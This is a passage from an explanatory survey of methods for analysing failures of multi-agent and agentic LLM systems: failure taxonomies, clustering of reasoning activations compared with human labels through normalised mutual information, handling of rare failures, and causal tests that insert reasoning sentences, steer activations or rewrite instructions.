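Even perfect agreement on the labels wouldn't show that the list is complete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and GitHub and sorted them into 65 types. In an inspection of 50 cases, MAST had no suitable category for 39. When the researchers instead checked which of the 65 types had a counterpart in MAST, 33 of the same 50 cases belonged to types without one. The two methods agreed on 36 cases (κ of about 0.32). MAST probably misses many of these failures, but deciding whether a failure fits a category takes judgement.

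Part of the mismatch comes from the kinds of systems that Cemri and colleagues studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private information. Several MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, depend on a shared process and so don't occur in these systems, while some failures that do occur have no equivalent in MAST. A human taxonomy can therefore be accurate for the systems it was based on but a poor reference for others.

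### Internal states and the meaning of sentences

The tools above group agents by what they wrote or did. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, instead grouped internal states and checked whether the groups matched the meaning of the text. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid world, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move.

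For each of 153,622 sentences of reasoning, they averaged the model's activations at one layer. They used k-means to find 12 clusters in a sample of 25,000 sentences. Many of the sentences also had separate labels for what they did, such as describing the grid, solving the problem, checking or concluding. They compared the clusters with these labels on 20,366 sentences, using normalised mutual information (NMI).

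Mutual information measures how much knowing a sentence's cluster reduces uncertainty about its label. If *X* is the cluster, *Y* is the label and *H* is entropy, the most common normalised version is

$$NMI = \frac{2\,[H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)]}{H(X) + H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the cluster is known. NMI is 0 if the clusters say nothing about the labels and 1 if each cluster corresponds to exactly one label.

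Okcu and colleagues found an NMI of 0.131. For example, suppose there are two clusters of 100 sentences, and each sentence is labelled either "describing" or "solving". NMI would be 0.131 if 71 sentences in the first cluster were "describing" and 71 in the second were "solving". Guessing a sentence's label from its cluster would then be right 71% of the time, compared with 50% without the cluster, but calling the second cluster "solving" would be wrong for 29 of its 100 sentences.

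NMI also depends on the number of groups. With 12 clusters of equal size and four equally common labels, even clusters that never mixed two labels would score only 0.72. In that case, a score of 0.131 would mean that knowing a sentence's cluster removes about 18% of the uncertainty about its label. The match is still weak, though random clusters would score almost exactly 0 with so many sentences.

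Some of the mismatch may come from the labels. gpt-oss-20b itself assigned the broad labels used elsewhere in the study, and the researchers compared its answers with 152 sentences they had labelled blind. The model was right 91% of the time when it labelled a sentence as concluding or answering, but only 32% of the time when it labelled one as checking. The researchers therefore treat the results for checking as exploratory.

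The clusters may also reflect real differences that the labels don't describe. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences where the model settled on its final choice of move, but only 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same decisions. This cluster is therefore related to the model's behaviour, even though no simple label fits it. Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number, which avoids suggesting a human concept that may not be there.

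Taxi clusters text rather than activations, so the 0.131 doesn't measure how well its categories match human ones. Making the same comparison for Taxi would take fairly little work. People could label a few hundred steps without seeing the clusters, and the researchers could then calculate the NMI between the labels and the clusters.

### Cluster counts and rare failures

Okcu and colleagues also tried HDBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't force every item into a cluster. It formed more clearly separated groups but left out 77.1% of the sentences as noise, so a report based on it would have described less than a quarter of the reasoning. Either algorithm is a reasonable choice, but the researchers used k-means for the main analysis, partly because it covers every sentence.

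Since there is no single correct number of clusters, researchers can repeat the analysis with several numbers and keep only the patterns that appear each time. They can also test the categories on held-out records. When Dar did this, knowing an agent's current behaviour reduced uncertainty about its next behaviour from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits. His categories therefore capture something regular about how the agents work. But categories that people would find meaningless could also pass this test, so the test can't replace human labels.

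A category is also better supported if it predicts something that wasn't used to define it. Dar asked a decision model whether each of 1,546 "vulnerable" verdicts explained how an attacker could reach the code. Verdicts with such an explanation were right 18% of the time, compared with 9% for those without one. The decision model therefore probably picked up a real difference, although most verdicts in both groups were wrong.

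Rare failures are easy to miss in a sample. If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, a random sample of 100 runs has only about a 10% chance of containing it. Grouping every step into categories avoids sampling at first, but the problem returns if a model names each category after reading only a few steps near its centre. With 87,140 steps in 36 categories, the average category has about 2,400 steps. A failure that occurred 20 times would make up less than 1% of a category that size, and the model would almost certainly miss it.

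Adding records with known rare failures and checking whether the system finds them would show how much it misses. Taxi has a similar test for its automatic checks. A user can list records that contain a known failure, and the program reports an error if the check misses any of them. This makes old failures less likely to return unnoticed, but it doesn't help find new ones.

*Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that distinguish successful runs from failed ones. This comparison can't find a fault that is present in every run, so the paper adds a separate check for such faults. The common timestamps in medical images caused a similar problem for clustering image explanations.

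### Testing whether a pattern causes failure

A pattern can be common in failed runs without causing them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studies only runs that ended with a wrong answer. Suppose one agent ignores another's message in 30% of those runs. If this also happens in 30% of successful runs, ignored messages probably aren't the reason for the failures, but a study of failed runs alone couldn't show this.

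The agent's own explanation isn't enough either. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In 753 decisions where they could identify a sentence that committed to a move, the model's preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens (words or parts of words). An analyst who took that sentence as the moment of decision would usually look too late in the record. In three other cases, the model moved towards a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked, that the wall blocked its way, so a label such as "did not notice the wall" would have been wrong.

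The written reasoning still affects the model's choice. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different decision, its choice tended to follow that reasoning rather than the grid in front of it. They also inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched every time if it had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was 95% or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

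These experiments show that text can change the model's choice, but an inserted sentence that names a move is much more direct than most reasons in an ordinary record. One could test a particular reason by removing or reversing it and letting the agent continue from there.

Changing the internal states had much less effect. The researchers could predict fairly well from the activations how decided the model was. But when they pushed the activations towards a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens at one layer produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. So activations can contain information about a decision without being an easy way to control it. The failed edits don't rule out that the model uses this information, since other edits might work.

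David and colleagues tested their patterns by changing the agent's instructions. Their program first checks how well the features it found predict success or failure on held-out runs. If they predict poorly, it leaves the instructions unchanged. Otherwise, a language model writes corrections based on the features and adds them to the instructions. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that agents solve with web searches, this raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points, or about 11 more successes in 210 runs.

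The gain is small for a test with only 42 tasks, each run five times. Better instructions might also help for reasons unrelated to the pattern. David and colleagues partly address this with a control in which a model reads some failed and successful runs and rewrites the instructions once, without clustering. They report that their method did significantly better overall, but also call the control competitive. A more specific test would correct one suspected cause at a time and check whether failures in that cluster become rarer while those in other clusters stay as frequent.
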